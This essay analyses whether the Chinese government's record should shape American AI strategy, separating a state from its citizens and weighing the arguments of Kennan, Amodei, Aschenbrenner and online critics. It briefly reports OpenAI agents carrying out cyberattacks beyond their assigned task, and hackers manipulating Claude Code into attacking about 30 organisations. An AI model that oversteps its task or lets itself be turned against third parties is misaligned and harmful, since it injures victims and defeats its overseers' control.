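# Whether a rival state's conduct should shape AI strategy, and how to separate a government from its people

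## Government, state and people: the distinctions the debate depends on

American arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on the behaviour of another government, nearly always China's. Officials and company heads cite that government's record to argue for building advanced AI quickly or for keeping computer chips from Chinese firms. Some people cite the same record to argue for keeping Chinese citizens out of American laboratories. Each of these proposals needs its own support. Showing that a government jails its critics and steals industrial secrets leaves open what another country should do about AI, and what, if anything, that conduct reveals about the government's citizens.

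The word "China" can mean a territory, a set of officials, a party or 1.4 billion people, and a claim that is true of one of these is often false of another.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | The lasting apparatus of rule over a territory: its laws, courts, army and offices | The People's Republic of China |
| Government | The people who hold the state's offices and direct it at a given time | The premier and his ministers |
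| Ruling party | The organisation that chooses those people and sets their course | The Communist Party of China |
| Citizens | Everyone whom the state's law counts as a member | A student in Boston with a Chinese passport |
| People of shared ancestry | Everyone whose family came from the country, whatever passport they hold | An American with Chinese grandparents |
| Conduct | What a government has done or ordered | A prison sentence for a critic |
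| National character | The personality or moral traits that a nation's people supposedly share | "They are secretive by nature" |

Citizenship and ancestry don't always match. A Chinese citizen may be Tibetan or Korean by descent, and a Singaporean with Chinese ancestors may never have set foot in China. Evidence of a state's conduct includes orders, verdicts and victims, whereas national character is a hypothesis about millions of personalities, which psychologists have ways of testing.

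### China's party-state

China is a party-state, meaning that one party controls the government, the courts and the army. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes how this control works. At every level down to small towns, the party's leader outranks the head of the government, so a provincial party secretary stands above the governor. The army formally serves the party, not the country. A party commission oversees the supreme court, the prosecutors and the ministries that run the police and the intelligence service. Provincial assemblies elect most of the national legislature from candidate lists that the party supplies. Because the party oversees the courts, a Chinese court's sentence on a dissident is fair evidence about the leadership, whereas an independent court's ruling would not be.

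Members of the Chinese Communist Party are a small part of China's population. *CPC membership grows to over 101 million* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the party had nearly 101.29 million members at the end of 2025. The National Bureau of Statistics of China, in *National Economy Pushed Forward with Innovation-led and High-quality Development* (2026), put the population at 1,404.89 million on the same date. Members were therefore about 7.2 per cent of all residents, or 8.6 per cent of those aged 16 and over. People have to apply to join, and the party vets them, so membership reflects a choice in a way that citizenship does not. Membership rarely brings power. According to *중국 공산당원 1억128만명…대졸 이상 60%, 당원 수 증가율은 둔화* (2026), in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, 7.43 million members were party and government officials, while 26.07 million were farmers, herders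 and fishers. About one resident in 190 is therefore a party member who works as an official.

China's leaders reject the separation of party and people. In September 2020 Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, listed five things that the Chinese people would never allow. He said they would never allow anyone to "separate the CPC from the Chinese people" (English text reproduced in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *General Secretary Xi's 5 "Nevers"*). The China Project's *Xi takes aim at Pompeo, with the ‘five never allows’* (2020) links the statement to a July speech by the US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo. Xi repeated the point at the party's centenary, when he called any such attempt "bound to fail" (Xinhua, *Any attempt to divide CPC from Chinese people 'bound to fail'*, 2021). Anyone who holds ordinary Chinese people answerable for the party's acts accepts, perhaps without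 noticing, the party's claim to speak for them.

### The AI race and export controls

The "AI race" is the view that the United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI first, and that coming first matters greatly. The Washington think tank Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) includes a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In most versions, the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

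Both experts on the programme thought the picture was too simple. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, said that American laboratories are fixed on AGI, while Chinese policymakers mainly want AI used in factories, hospitals and government services. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, thought that China does have a political and economic drive to race. He said that talk of a race in the United States serves more to justify policies after the fact.

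Export controls are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. The US government uses them to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips. Chan thinks the controls slow Chinese laboratories in the near term by limiting the computing power available for training large models. Over a longer period, he added, they give Chinese policymakers a strong reason to build a chip industry that needs nothing from abroad.

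### Three inferences from a government's record

People draw at least three kinds of conclusion from a government's record, and each needs premises of its own.

One argument from a government's record is a forecast that it will do again what it has done before. This reasoning is common and often sound. It is strongest when someone can identify the cause of the earlier behaviour and show that the cause persists and the new situation is similar. A government that already monitors dissidents through their phones will probably use AI for the same purpose, because it still has the motive and the police ministry to do so. That record is weaker evidence of how the government would treat an agreement to prevent AI accidents, where its own safety might be at stake.

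A forecast of how a rival government will behave is not enough to choose a strategy. Two people who expect the worst of Beijing may still disagree about whether to race to build advanced AI, restrict trade or negotiate a treaty with inspections. To choose, they need to know whether each strategy would change the outcome, what drawbacks it would have and how Beijing would respond. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is among those who argue from Beijing's record that democracies need to lead in AI, and his argument also depends on premises about these questions.

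Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, points out that a race implies a finish line, and perhaps a decisive edge for whoever crosses it first. He quotes the technology analyst Dan Wang, who doubts that edge because China trails the United States in AI, but not by years, so Chinese laboratories could probably follow closely if an American one reached superintelligence. Wang notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Roggeveen replies that being first with the bomb did matter in the Second World War, though coming second or third may have mattered much less in the Cold War. For him, whether being first matters depends on how powerful a weapon AI will be, and whether the two countries are in a struggle for survival or a contest for advantage. Beijing's treatment of its critics has no bearing on how powerful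 AI will be, though it may bear a little on the nature of the rivalry.

The remaining conclusion is about individual people, and the gap between premise and conclusion is much wider here. Inferring "this engineer is likely to steal secrets" from "this government steals secrets" requires some link between the engineer and the theft, such as that she took part in it, approves of it, or could be forced into it by the government. Her passport doesn't establish any of these. She did not choose the government in a free election, and she is probably not in the party. The premise even counts somewhat against the conclusion, because the critics the government jails are mostly its own citizens.

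This reasoning also confuses the share of thieves who hold a given nationality with the share of that nationality who are thieves. An employer learns very little from the first figure without the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 engineers from one country work abroad and 50 of them steal secrets for their government. Every thief working for that government then comes from that country, but 99.95 per cent of the engineers have stolen nothing.

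The strongest objection to separating a government from its people is that the government can coerce them whatever they want. It could threaten a researcher's parents until she hands over what she knows. The Chinese Communist Party also courts people abroad by descent, and the Congressional Research Service describes a United Front Work Department that tries to win over groups outside the party, with a focus on the ethnic-Chinese diaspora. An employer may reasonably worry about coercion, but the worry is about the government's power, and an honest researcher with parents in China is as exposed to it as a dishonest one. The risk may justify guarding the secret or protecting her, but it doesn't justify thinking worse of her. The department's efforts also don't show that it has won over any particular person.

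Even if a government were certain to misuse AI and strict chip controls were the correct response, we could not conclude anything from that about the honesty of a graduate student from Wuhan.

### George Kennan on Soviet conduct

George Kennan's essays on the Soviet Union carefully separate these inferences but conflate them in places. In February 1946, Kennan was the chargé d'affaires at the American embassy in Moscow. According to Teaching American History's *The Long Telegram*, his superiors had asked why the Soviet Union opposed the new World Bank and International Monetary Fund, and he answered with a five-part essay on Soviet motives and how to meet them. Early in 1947, he wrote a second essay at the request of James Forrestal, then Secretary of the Navy. *Foreign Affairs* published it that July under the signature "X", according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004). Kennan proposed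 a policy of containment, which became central to American strategy in the Cold War.

Kennan (1947), in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, traced the Soviet regime's behaviour to "ideology and circumstances". Marxist doctrine had taught the Soviet leaders that the capitalist world was their enemy. They took power as a small minority, faced civil war and foreign intervention, and built a dictatorship to keep control. Once they had announced the end of capitalism inside Russia, they had no domestic enemy left to justify the secret police, so they needed a foreign one. Kennan attributed the regime's secrecy, duplicity and suspicion to that need, and he expected them to last until "the internal nature of Soviet power is changed".

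Kennan (1946) wrote that Soviet power, unlike Hitler's Germany, followed no fixed plan, took no unnecessary risks and usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. He concluded that the West could handle the problem through firmness and without a general war. Because both regimes were brutal, this conclusion depended on how each behaved toward risk. In the 1947 article he also warned against threats and bluster, because a government that has lost face may be unable to give way even when it wants to. He thought steady pressure would promote "either the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

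In the telegram, Kennan wrote that the party line did not represent the natural outlook of the Russian people. They were "friendly to outside world", wanted peace, and in private often resisted the propaganda. The line bound only the "apparatus of power", meaning the party, the secret police and the government, and "it is exclusively with these that we have to deal". He also wrote that Russia's old sense of insecurity had later become a fear of the more advanced West, which afflicted the rulers more than the people. In 1947 he described the population as tired and disillusioned but talented, and cited as evidence how eagerly people had used the small freedom the regime gave the Church during the war.

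Kennan does not always keep the government separate from the people. A passage in the telegram on the poor information that reaches Soviet leaders begins with the "oriental secretiveness and conspiracy which pervades this Government", but the next sentence refers to "the very disrespect of Russians for objective truth". Shortly afterwards he describes intrigue as something "at which Russians are past masters". In the article, he likewise writes that the Soviet leaders' doubts about peaceful coexistence came from a "Russian-Asiatic world", and that caution and deception find a natural appreciation in "the Russian or the oriental mind". Near the end he mentions a "Russian capacity for self-delusion", although the deluded people in that sentence are the men in the Kremlin. Elsewhere he writes "the Russians" when he plainly means the Soviet government, which is risky shorthand but different from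 making a claim about the Russian mind.

Kennan's explanation of Soviet secrecy does not depend on these remarks, because it rests on the needs of a dictatorship. They also fit poorly with the rest of what he wrote. A public that sees through its government's propaganda can hardly be one that does not believe in truth. And if Soviet conduct had come from a national mind, a change of regime would not have altered it, and containment would have had no prospect of ending. Kennan's favourable remarks deserve some caution too. "Friendly to outside world" is still a generalisation about a whole people, from a diplomat with no means of surveying them.

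The same slip appears in the speech that Xi seems to have been answering, which separates the party from the people but still casts suspicion on people who have nothing to do with the party. In *Communist China and the Free World's Future*, Pompeo (2020) called the Chinese a "freedom-loving people who are completely distinct from the Chinese Communist Party". Jonathan Pollack, in Brookings' *Pompeo's recent speech and US-China relations*, observed that Trump administration officials had taken to saying "the CCP", apparently in the hope of making the party the principal villain. Yet Pompeo also said of Chinese students and employees in the United States that "too many of them" come to steal intellectual property, without giving a number or a share. Thomas Wright, in *Pompeo's surreal speech on China*, objected that Pompeo praised the Chinese people while generalising about the ill intent of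 Chinese students.

### Four tests

Four questions help distinguish wariness of a government from hostility to its people. They apply equally to American conduct as seen from Beijing and Chinese conduct as seen from Washington.

1. Who is the target: a government, a company, a citizen, or anyone of a certain ancestry? The answer depends on whom a claim or a rule actually reaches, which may differ from whom its author names. Pompeo named the party, and his remark about theft fell on students.

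2. What evidence supports the claim? For a government, the evidence is what it has ordered and done. For a group of people, it has to concern those people, and it has to include the ones who did nothing wrong. Kennan could point to decades of Soviet decisions in support of his account of the regime. For the "oriental mind" he pointed to nothing comparable.

3. Would the speaker apply the same standard to his or her own government? Edelman reported on the Brookings programme that European officials worry about depending on American AI companies, because they have seen Washington as well as Beijing turn technological advantage into a weapon. He added that the two had done so in very different ways. That is a fair answer, provided that someone spells out the differences. One standard can still yield two verdicts. Kennan closed his telegram with a related concern, that Americans might become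 like the people they were coping with.

4. Can the person or body escape the judgment by acting differently? A government can release prisoners or admit inspectors, and a company can sometimes change its owners. A citizen can change passports only slowly, if at all, and nobody can change their ancestry. Kennan's forecast passes this test, since he named the change that would end it. His remark about the Russian mind fails, because no Russian could have done anything to get out from under it.

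## The argument that Beijing's record gives democracies reason to lead in AI

Kennan's policy toward Moscow rested on a forecast of how the Soviet government would behave and a judgment about what would restrain it. The main argument for an American lead in AI has the same two parts, applied to Beijing. Unlike containment, it also depends on the claim that one technology could settle the contest.

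### The texts and their premises

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei gave an early version of this argument and called it an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use military superiority as pressure and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive, until its adversaries preferred the bargain to competing.

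Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more military case the same year in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance over everyone without it. He argues that a dictator who had it could also make his rule permanent, since robot police and soldiers would never join a coup.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, made the argument to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In his testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), he said that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most important thing within American control that could let the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) close the gap. Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, a much longer essay that Axios' *Behind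 the Curtain* (2026) described as a sequel to the first. It ranks the actors he fears and proposes limits for democracies too. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) restated the company's case by contrasting a future in which democracies hold a large lead with one in which China has caught up.

The texts differ in tone and in some details, but they share roughly these premises:

1. AI that outperforms people at nearly everything may arrive within a few years.
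2. A government that has such AI while others lack it could overpower them, and could control its own people more completely than any past dictatorship.
3. China is the authoritarian country most able to build it.
4. The Chinese government's record suggests that it would use the AI for repression at home and power abroad.
5. Democratic governments might abuse it as well, but they are less likely to, and easier to correct.
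6. Democracies can get and keep a lead by means that do less harm than the danger they avert.

If all six claims hold, democracies have good reason to seek a lead. Beijing's record is the main evidence for only one of them, the claim about how Beijing would use powerful AI. That record also bears on the comparison with democratic governments, which is a large, separate question.

### Whom Amodei fears, and in what order

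Amodei picks out actors by their access to AI, their existing political power, and any history of repression. He puts the CCP first because China is second only to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI industries come second, followed by undemocratic countries that host large datacentres, and then AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for him as the head of one.

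Amodei denies any animus toward China and calls it "simply" the country that most combines these features. He writes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression by the CCP and have no voice in what their government does. Chhabra told the senators that the contest was "between systems of government, not peoples". Both men are right to direct their concern at the government rather than its people. China would also rank lower on Amodei's list if its government, which he describes as "currently" autocratic, became freer.

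Chhabra's distinction between a government and its people is harder to keep in practice. He described Chinese entrepreneurs and consumers who want the best AI as victims of the CCP's system, but Anthropic's own rule keeps them from using its models. The company may have good reasons for that rule, but it is a measure against a government that also restricts people who did nothing wrong.

Because democracies are on the list, Amodei sets limits for them. He says they should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Kennan ended his telegram with a similar worry. Amodei rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. He thinks fully autonomous weapons and AI that advises on strategy have legitimate uses, so for these he asks for great care and for oversight, perhaps from outside the executive branch.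 His main fear is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

He doubts that existing American law is enough. He thinks the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil-liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment. Here a supporter of the argument is applying the same-standard test to a democracy, and his concern bears on the premise that democracies are safer because they have safeguards. If AI lets a few officials get around those safeguards, then arming democracies with AI weakens the reason for trusting them with it.

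### Xinjiang

The strongest part of the record concerns Xinjiang, in north-western China, home to most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people. Anthropic says security agencies there combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Aschenbrenner writes that the government recently put a million Uyghurs in camps, and that across the country it tracks phones, keeps DNA databases and recruits citizens to report on their neighbours.

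Human rights investigators did the original research here, and they are better sources than an AI company or a writer who wants America to win the race. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police in Xinjiang used. It found that the app sent data to a central system that picked out people for investigation, sometimes for lawful behaviour such as using too much electricity. The United Nations human rights office concluded in 2022 that serious human rights violations had taken place in the region.

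This record supports a fairly confident forecast that the Chinese government would use better AI to increase surveillance at home. Repression has always needed people to carry it out, and some of them refuse. Amodei and Anthropic both argue that AI systems might do the same work without refusing and at far lower cost, which is a reason to expect something worse than increased surveillance.

Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China, which creates a difficulty for the argument because surveillance doesn't require the best model in the world. A police ministry could still read everyone's messages with last year's model. An American lead would therefore do little for the people most likely to suffer unless it came with other measures. Amodei's 2024 essay proposes that his coalition use its lead to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries and to get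 uncensored information to their citizens. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would offer Beijing a deal that guarantees noninterference in its affairs once the United States has clearly won. His plan would do nothing for the Uyghurs, even though they are part of his case for racing.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a hacking campaign that used Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Chhabra, the company detected the campaign in September. The hackers had manipulated Claude Code into attacking about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, manufacturers and government agencies. The AI found weaknesses, exploited them, and wrote up the credentials it had stolen. It carried out about 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations, and people stepped in only at the main decision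 points.

Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company could see what the AI did from its own records, but it had to infer who was giving the instructions, and for whom. Chhabra's statement gives the conclusion but not how Anthropic reached it. Outsiders could confirm little more than that Anthropic had made the attribution. Security researchers complained at the time that the company had not published the technical traces, such as server addresses, that investigators normally share so that others can look for the same intruder.

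The attribution is still probably right. Anthropic could see more of the campaign than anyone else, and American and allied officials have accused Beijing of similar hacking for years. But the company made the tool, investigated the misuse, and was asking Congress for policies that the finding supports, so the account of Beijing's external record shouldn't rest on this case alone.

The case also supports Chhabra's conclusion less well than he suggested. He used it to argue that America must hold the advantages in AI, but the hackers were using an American model, made by Anthropic, and a better model would have given them a better weapon. Anthropic's monitoring stopped them, so the episode is a reason to guard models and watch who uses them, but it gives little reason to build the next one sooner.

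### Repression at home and threats abroad

Critics of Amodei object that authoritarian rule concerns how a government treats its own people, while foreigners need to know whether it attacks other countries. The objection is logically sound, since many dictatorships have left their neighbours alone and some democracies have attacked theirs. Showing that Beijing is dangerous to other countries therefore requires evidence of how it treats them.

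Beijing's record also includes its conduct abroad. Besides the hacking, Aschenbrenner cites Beijing's stated aim of taking Taiwan, by force if necessary. He also mentions police who summon a family in China after their child joins a protest overseas. This transnational repression shows that domestic and foreign conduct are less separate than the objection assumes. Anthropic says that China has exported surveillance technology which other autocrats use against dissent. Chhabra adds that China applies economic pressure by using licences to control who may buy its rare earths and magnets.

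Some of these items are much more serious than others. Many governments spy, and many use trade to put pressure on other countries, as the American government does when it restricts chips. Selling surveillance equipment helps other governments repress people, but it isn't conquest. The claim on Taiwan is the most serious because it could lead to a war between nuclear powers. But it is a claim to one territory that Beijing regards as its own, so it is weak evidence of a plan to rule the world. The record gives reason to expect that Beijing would use powerful AI to coerce people and governments abroad, but it falls well short of supporting Amodei's worst case, a "global totalitarian dictatorship".

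Aschenbrenner concedes, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP", and allows that it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. His argument is more like a case for insurance than a forecast. If the loss would be total and permanent, even a modest chance of it justifies precautions.

Seeking a lead in AI as insurance against Beijing can be sensible, but the risks it creates depend largely on how Beijing reacts. International relations scholars call it a security dilemma when one state's defensive measures look to another like preparations for attack, and the second state arms in response. The texts that argue for a democratic lead give Beijing plenty to worry about. Amodei hoped in 2024 that the entente might produce an "eternal 1991", which Americans would associate with the end of the Cold War but the rulers of a party-state would associate with the collapse of the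 Soviet Union. In 2026 he wanted democratic intelligence services to be able to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who reasoned as Aschenbrenner does, from capabilities and worst cases, would conclude that China could not risk coming second.

### Would a lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner's main evidence that a lead in AI would be decisive is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops, compared with an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 or 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could open the same gap. He thinks the leading side would probably be able to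 defeat even a nuclear deterrent, for instance by finding submarines that nobody can find today. Amodei says only that we can't be confident the deterrent would hold.

The Gulf War shows what a gap in weapons can do once an army has the weapons and has trained with them, but not that a lead in AI models would produce such a gap within a year or two. In *The Race to What?*, a post on his newsletter about AI and education, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why the argument leaves out manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances.

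Chhabra himself told the senators that China's manufacturing and defence industrial base was more than twice the size of America's, and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large. He said China had added over 400 gigawatts of electric capacity in 2024, more than ten times the American figure. He concluded that China was potentially "far better positioned to exploit powerful AI" for industry and for military mobilisation. If that is right, the country with the second-best models might field the better army. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would soon build the factories too, which may be true but is a further prediction.

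Anthropic has moved away from the idea of a single decisive moment. Its May 2026 paper describes a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, much as Sam Roggeveen did for the Lowy Institute. Amodei still worries that a leader whose AI designs its successors could gain a permanent lead. Speed matters less if there is no finish line, because a country that falls a few months behind can recover.

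### A lead without a sprint

The conclusion that democracies should lead in AI leaves open how fast they should develop it. A lead is the time between the first country reaching some level of AI and the second reaching it. A country can widen its lead by reaching that level sooner or by delaying its rival.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American laboratories could reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and Chinese ones in 30, a lead of six months. A crash programme that cut the American time to 20 months would extend the lead to ten. Export controls that delayed the Chinese laboratories to 42 months would extend it to 18, and the Americans could then spend a year on safety and still finish six months ahead.

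If the Chinese laboratories keep up mainly by copying, and so always arrive six months after the Americans, the crash programme does not lengthen the American lead. The Americans arrive in month 20 and the Chinese in month 26, and both have had less time to make the systems safe.

By Anthropic's account, the second case is close to the truth. Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent, but says they have stayed close through loopholes in the export controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It puts the American lead at "at least several months" and thinks that tighter policy could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly through export controls and security. According to an analysis it cites, Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per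 cent as much in 2027.

In January 2026, Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer that they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner wants a lead for the same purpose. He argues that a two-year lead would let the United States delay for six months at a critical point to check that its systems were safe, but he expects that with only two months it would race "no holds barred". The two best-known advocates of leading therefore both say that a lead would make slowing down possible. However, Amodei's 2024 version of the argument included "scaling quickly", and Anthropic still wants democracies to adopt AI faster.

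Using a lead this way has two weaknesses. First, someone has to decide to do it, and the companies that would have to wait are competing with one another as well as with China. To address this, Amodei proposes a common legal framework for companies in democracies. Second, chip controls become less effective over time. Kyle Chan noted that they also push Beijing to build its own chip industry, but Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began. Amodei agrees that China will eventually make its own chips, and doesn't think the controls can gain democracies more than a few years. The controls are therefore most valuable if powerful AI arrives within those years. If it takes 20, most of the lead will be gone before it matters, though Amodei would still not sell China the chips.

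### Is Beijing racing for AGI?

Much of the urgency comes from the belief that China is also racing to build AGI, but Aschenbrenner did not think it was when he wrote in 2024. He wrote "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", and expected trillion-dollar American computing projects and soaring revenues to make the stakes obvious to Beijing. This premise fits poorly with a policy of speed, because if American progress would alert Beijing, going faster would bring the rival effort sooner.

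Some evidence since then suggests that Beijing now takes AI more seriously. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping told officials to "face up to the gap" in basic theory and core technologies and to "firmly seize the initiative in AI". Chhabra reads this as a commitment to lead. Anthropic points to tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips, and to military strategists who hope AI will let China's army overtake America's. Some Chinese companies say openly that they want to build more than useful software. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal.

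However, Chinese policymakers' published plans fit Chan's view that they mainly want to put AI to practical use. Anthropic's paper describes a national initiative, AI+, to spread AI through the economy and the state, and a strong official interest in robots. Chhabra also told the senators that China was "expressly focused on adoption". The phrases he quoted from Xi mention AI but not AGI, and a leader who only wanted better factory robots would also complain about a shortage of chips. Wu's ambition doesn't commit the Politburo to anything, just as an American company's plans don't commit the White House.

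As of 2026, Beijing wants to be a leading AI power and to stop depending on American chips, and several Chinese companies are trying to reach the frontier of AI development. But it is unproven that the state has organised a crash effort to reach AGI first. Beijing could change course quickly, and outsiders might not notice for some time. That uncertainty is a reason to keep watching and to keep some margin, but a poor reason to act as though the crash effort had already begun.

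### The race as a lobbying argument

Companies have used China to argue for what they wanted anyway. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, arguing that the burden of complying with them would benefit China. Competition with China can evidently be used to argue both for selling it chips and for banning the sales. Amodei describes the argument from supporters of the sales that spreading American technology around the world helps "America to win", and compares it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American firm made the casings.

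Anthropic has interests of its own. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported accusations that the company stokes fear to limit competition, and noted its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Some of Chhabra's requests would have helped Anthropic commercially. He asked Congress to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to frontier models across the industry. Anthropic already had such a rule, so a law would have burdened its competitors more. He also suggested international standards for trusted AI, which he expected to strengthen the preference for American models in allied markets.

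On regulation, though, Anthropic doesn't fit the pattern. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company called for binding audits of frontier models in a mid-2026 essay that also treated AI as a strategic weapon. Amodei published principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Zvi's critical review, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei opposes broad preemption, meaning a federal law that would override the states' AI laws wholesale. Broad preemption is roughly what OpenAI had sought.

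None of these motives refutes the argument. Whether Chinese laboratories lack chips, and whether chip controls would delay them, doesn't depend on who gains from saying so. A motive matters when we have to take the speaker's word, which is a reason to want outside confirmation of Anthropic's attribution of the hacking campaign, or of its statement that the controls have been "incredibly successful". But it is no reason to reject an inference that anyone can check. If profit disqualified a speaker, we would have to ignore the chip sellers too.

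### Amodei's call to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable", arguing that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he had come to think that safety work could not keep up, and he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He still held that not building AI "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

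The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to slow development because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek coordination with Beijing. He wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he continued to back chip controls, protection against theft and measures against distillation.

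His view of Beijing had hardly changed in those eight months, but his estimate of the danger from the AI itself had, and that was enough to reverse his advice on speed. Someone can therefore be wary of the Chinese government and still favor slowing down, at least if they think the lead is large enough to give up part of it.

Critics question this argument. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark had argued that the original strategy was flawed and worked against American security, whatever one thinks of China. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other advantage. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time.

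The column draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Depending on these values, both players pause, both race, both would rather pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The columnist places Amodei's essay in the last group. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if its supply of chips is cut.

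A model with two players and four quantities can't predict what China would do, but it includes a factor that the argument from Beijing's record leaves out, how much Chinese leaders themselves fear losing control of AI. We can't infer the strength of that fear from the surveillance of Xinjiang. It might be strong, because the party has spent decades making sure nothing escapes its control.

Neither government welcomed the proposal. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI through technological barriers. The newspaper had a point about the chip controls, since Amodei wants them to hold China back.

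## Whether a future led by China's government would be worse than one led by America's

Amodei's case for a democratic lead assumes that democratic governments are less likely than Beijing to abuse very powerful AI. Tomás B. (2025) questioned that assumption in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an April 2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about the dangers of AI. ("USG" is the US government.) He accepted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it. He complained that Amodei, Aschenbrenner and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, treat the superiority of an American AGI as an axiom. As a citizen of neither country, he saw no obvious reason to cheer for either.

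The question drew 87 comments. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum later tried to estimate how good a future dominated by the CCP would be, and concluded that an American lead was better by an uncertain margin. The dispute returned to LessWrong in June 2026, when an essayist doubted both that China would win the race and that the world would be much worse off if it did. Few of the participants study China professionally, and several say so, but they give reasons for their views that are often missing from speeches about the race.

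### Openness, dissent and safety research

Erich Grunewald, in the highest-rated reply to Tomás B., gave a reason that doesn't depend on either country's values. The Chinese state censors news and controls the media, so the world would be less likely to hear about near-disasters or reckless decisions at a Chinese AI project. He cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID-19. He granted that the United States hid the Manhattan Project, but that was long ago. Another commenter, ProgramCrafter, answered that the top laboratories publish little wherever they are, so the two countries are equally opaque. That may be true of technical work, but employees and reporters also reveal secrets, and American newspapers can publish leaks that China would censor.

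Jackson Wagner thought people should ask whether a country's laboratories can make a superintelligence obedient before they ask what its leaders would do with one. He wanted to know where China's independent AI evaluators were, and whether anyone at a Chinese laboratory had resigned over safety, as several people have at OpenAI. Mitchell Porter pointed him to a May 2024 report by Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China. Concordia counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier models, and 11 research groups that wrote many of them. China therefore had a small safety field, though the count is now more than two years old. The report doesn't show whether anyone had resigned over safety, which is the harder question for China.

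Tests of AI models did little to settle the question. Ram Potham cited one by Cisco, the network equipment company, in which DeepSeek's R1 failed to block any of the harmful prompts. Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to block 96 per cent of them and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86 per cent, so the two American models differed more from each other than Llama did from R1. All three models are long out of date, and the test measured the results of companies' choices rather than governments' intentions.

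### Elections and succession

Wagner also argued that American voters would get a couple of chances to change the country's direction before AI settles its long-term future. If AI threw millions out of work, he expected American politics to shift quickly, perhaps toward a guaranteed income.

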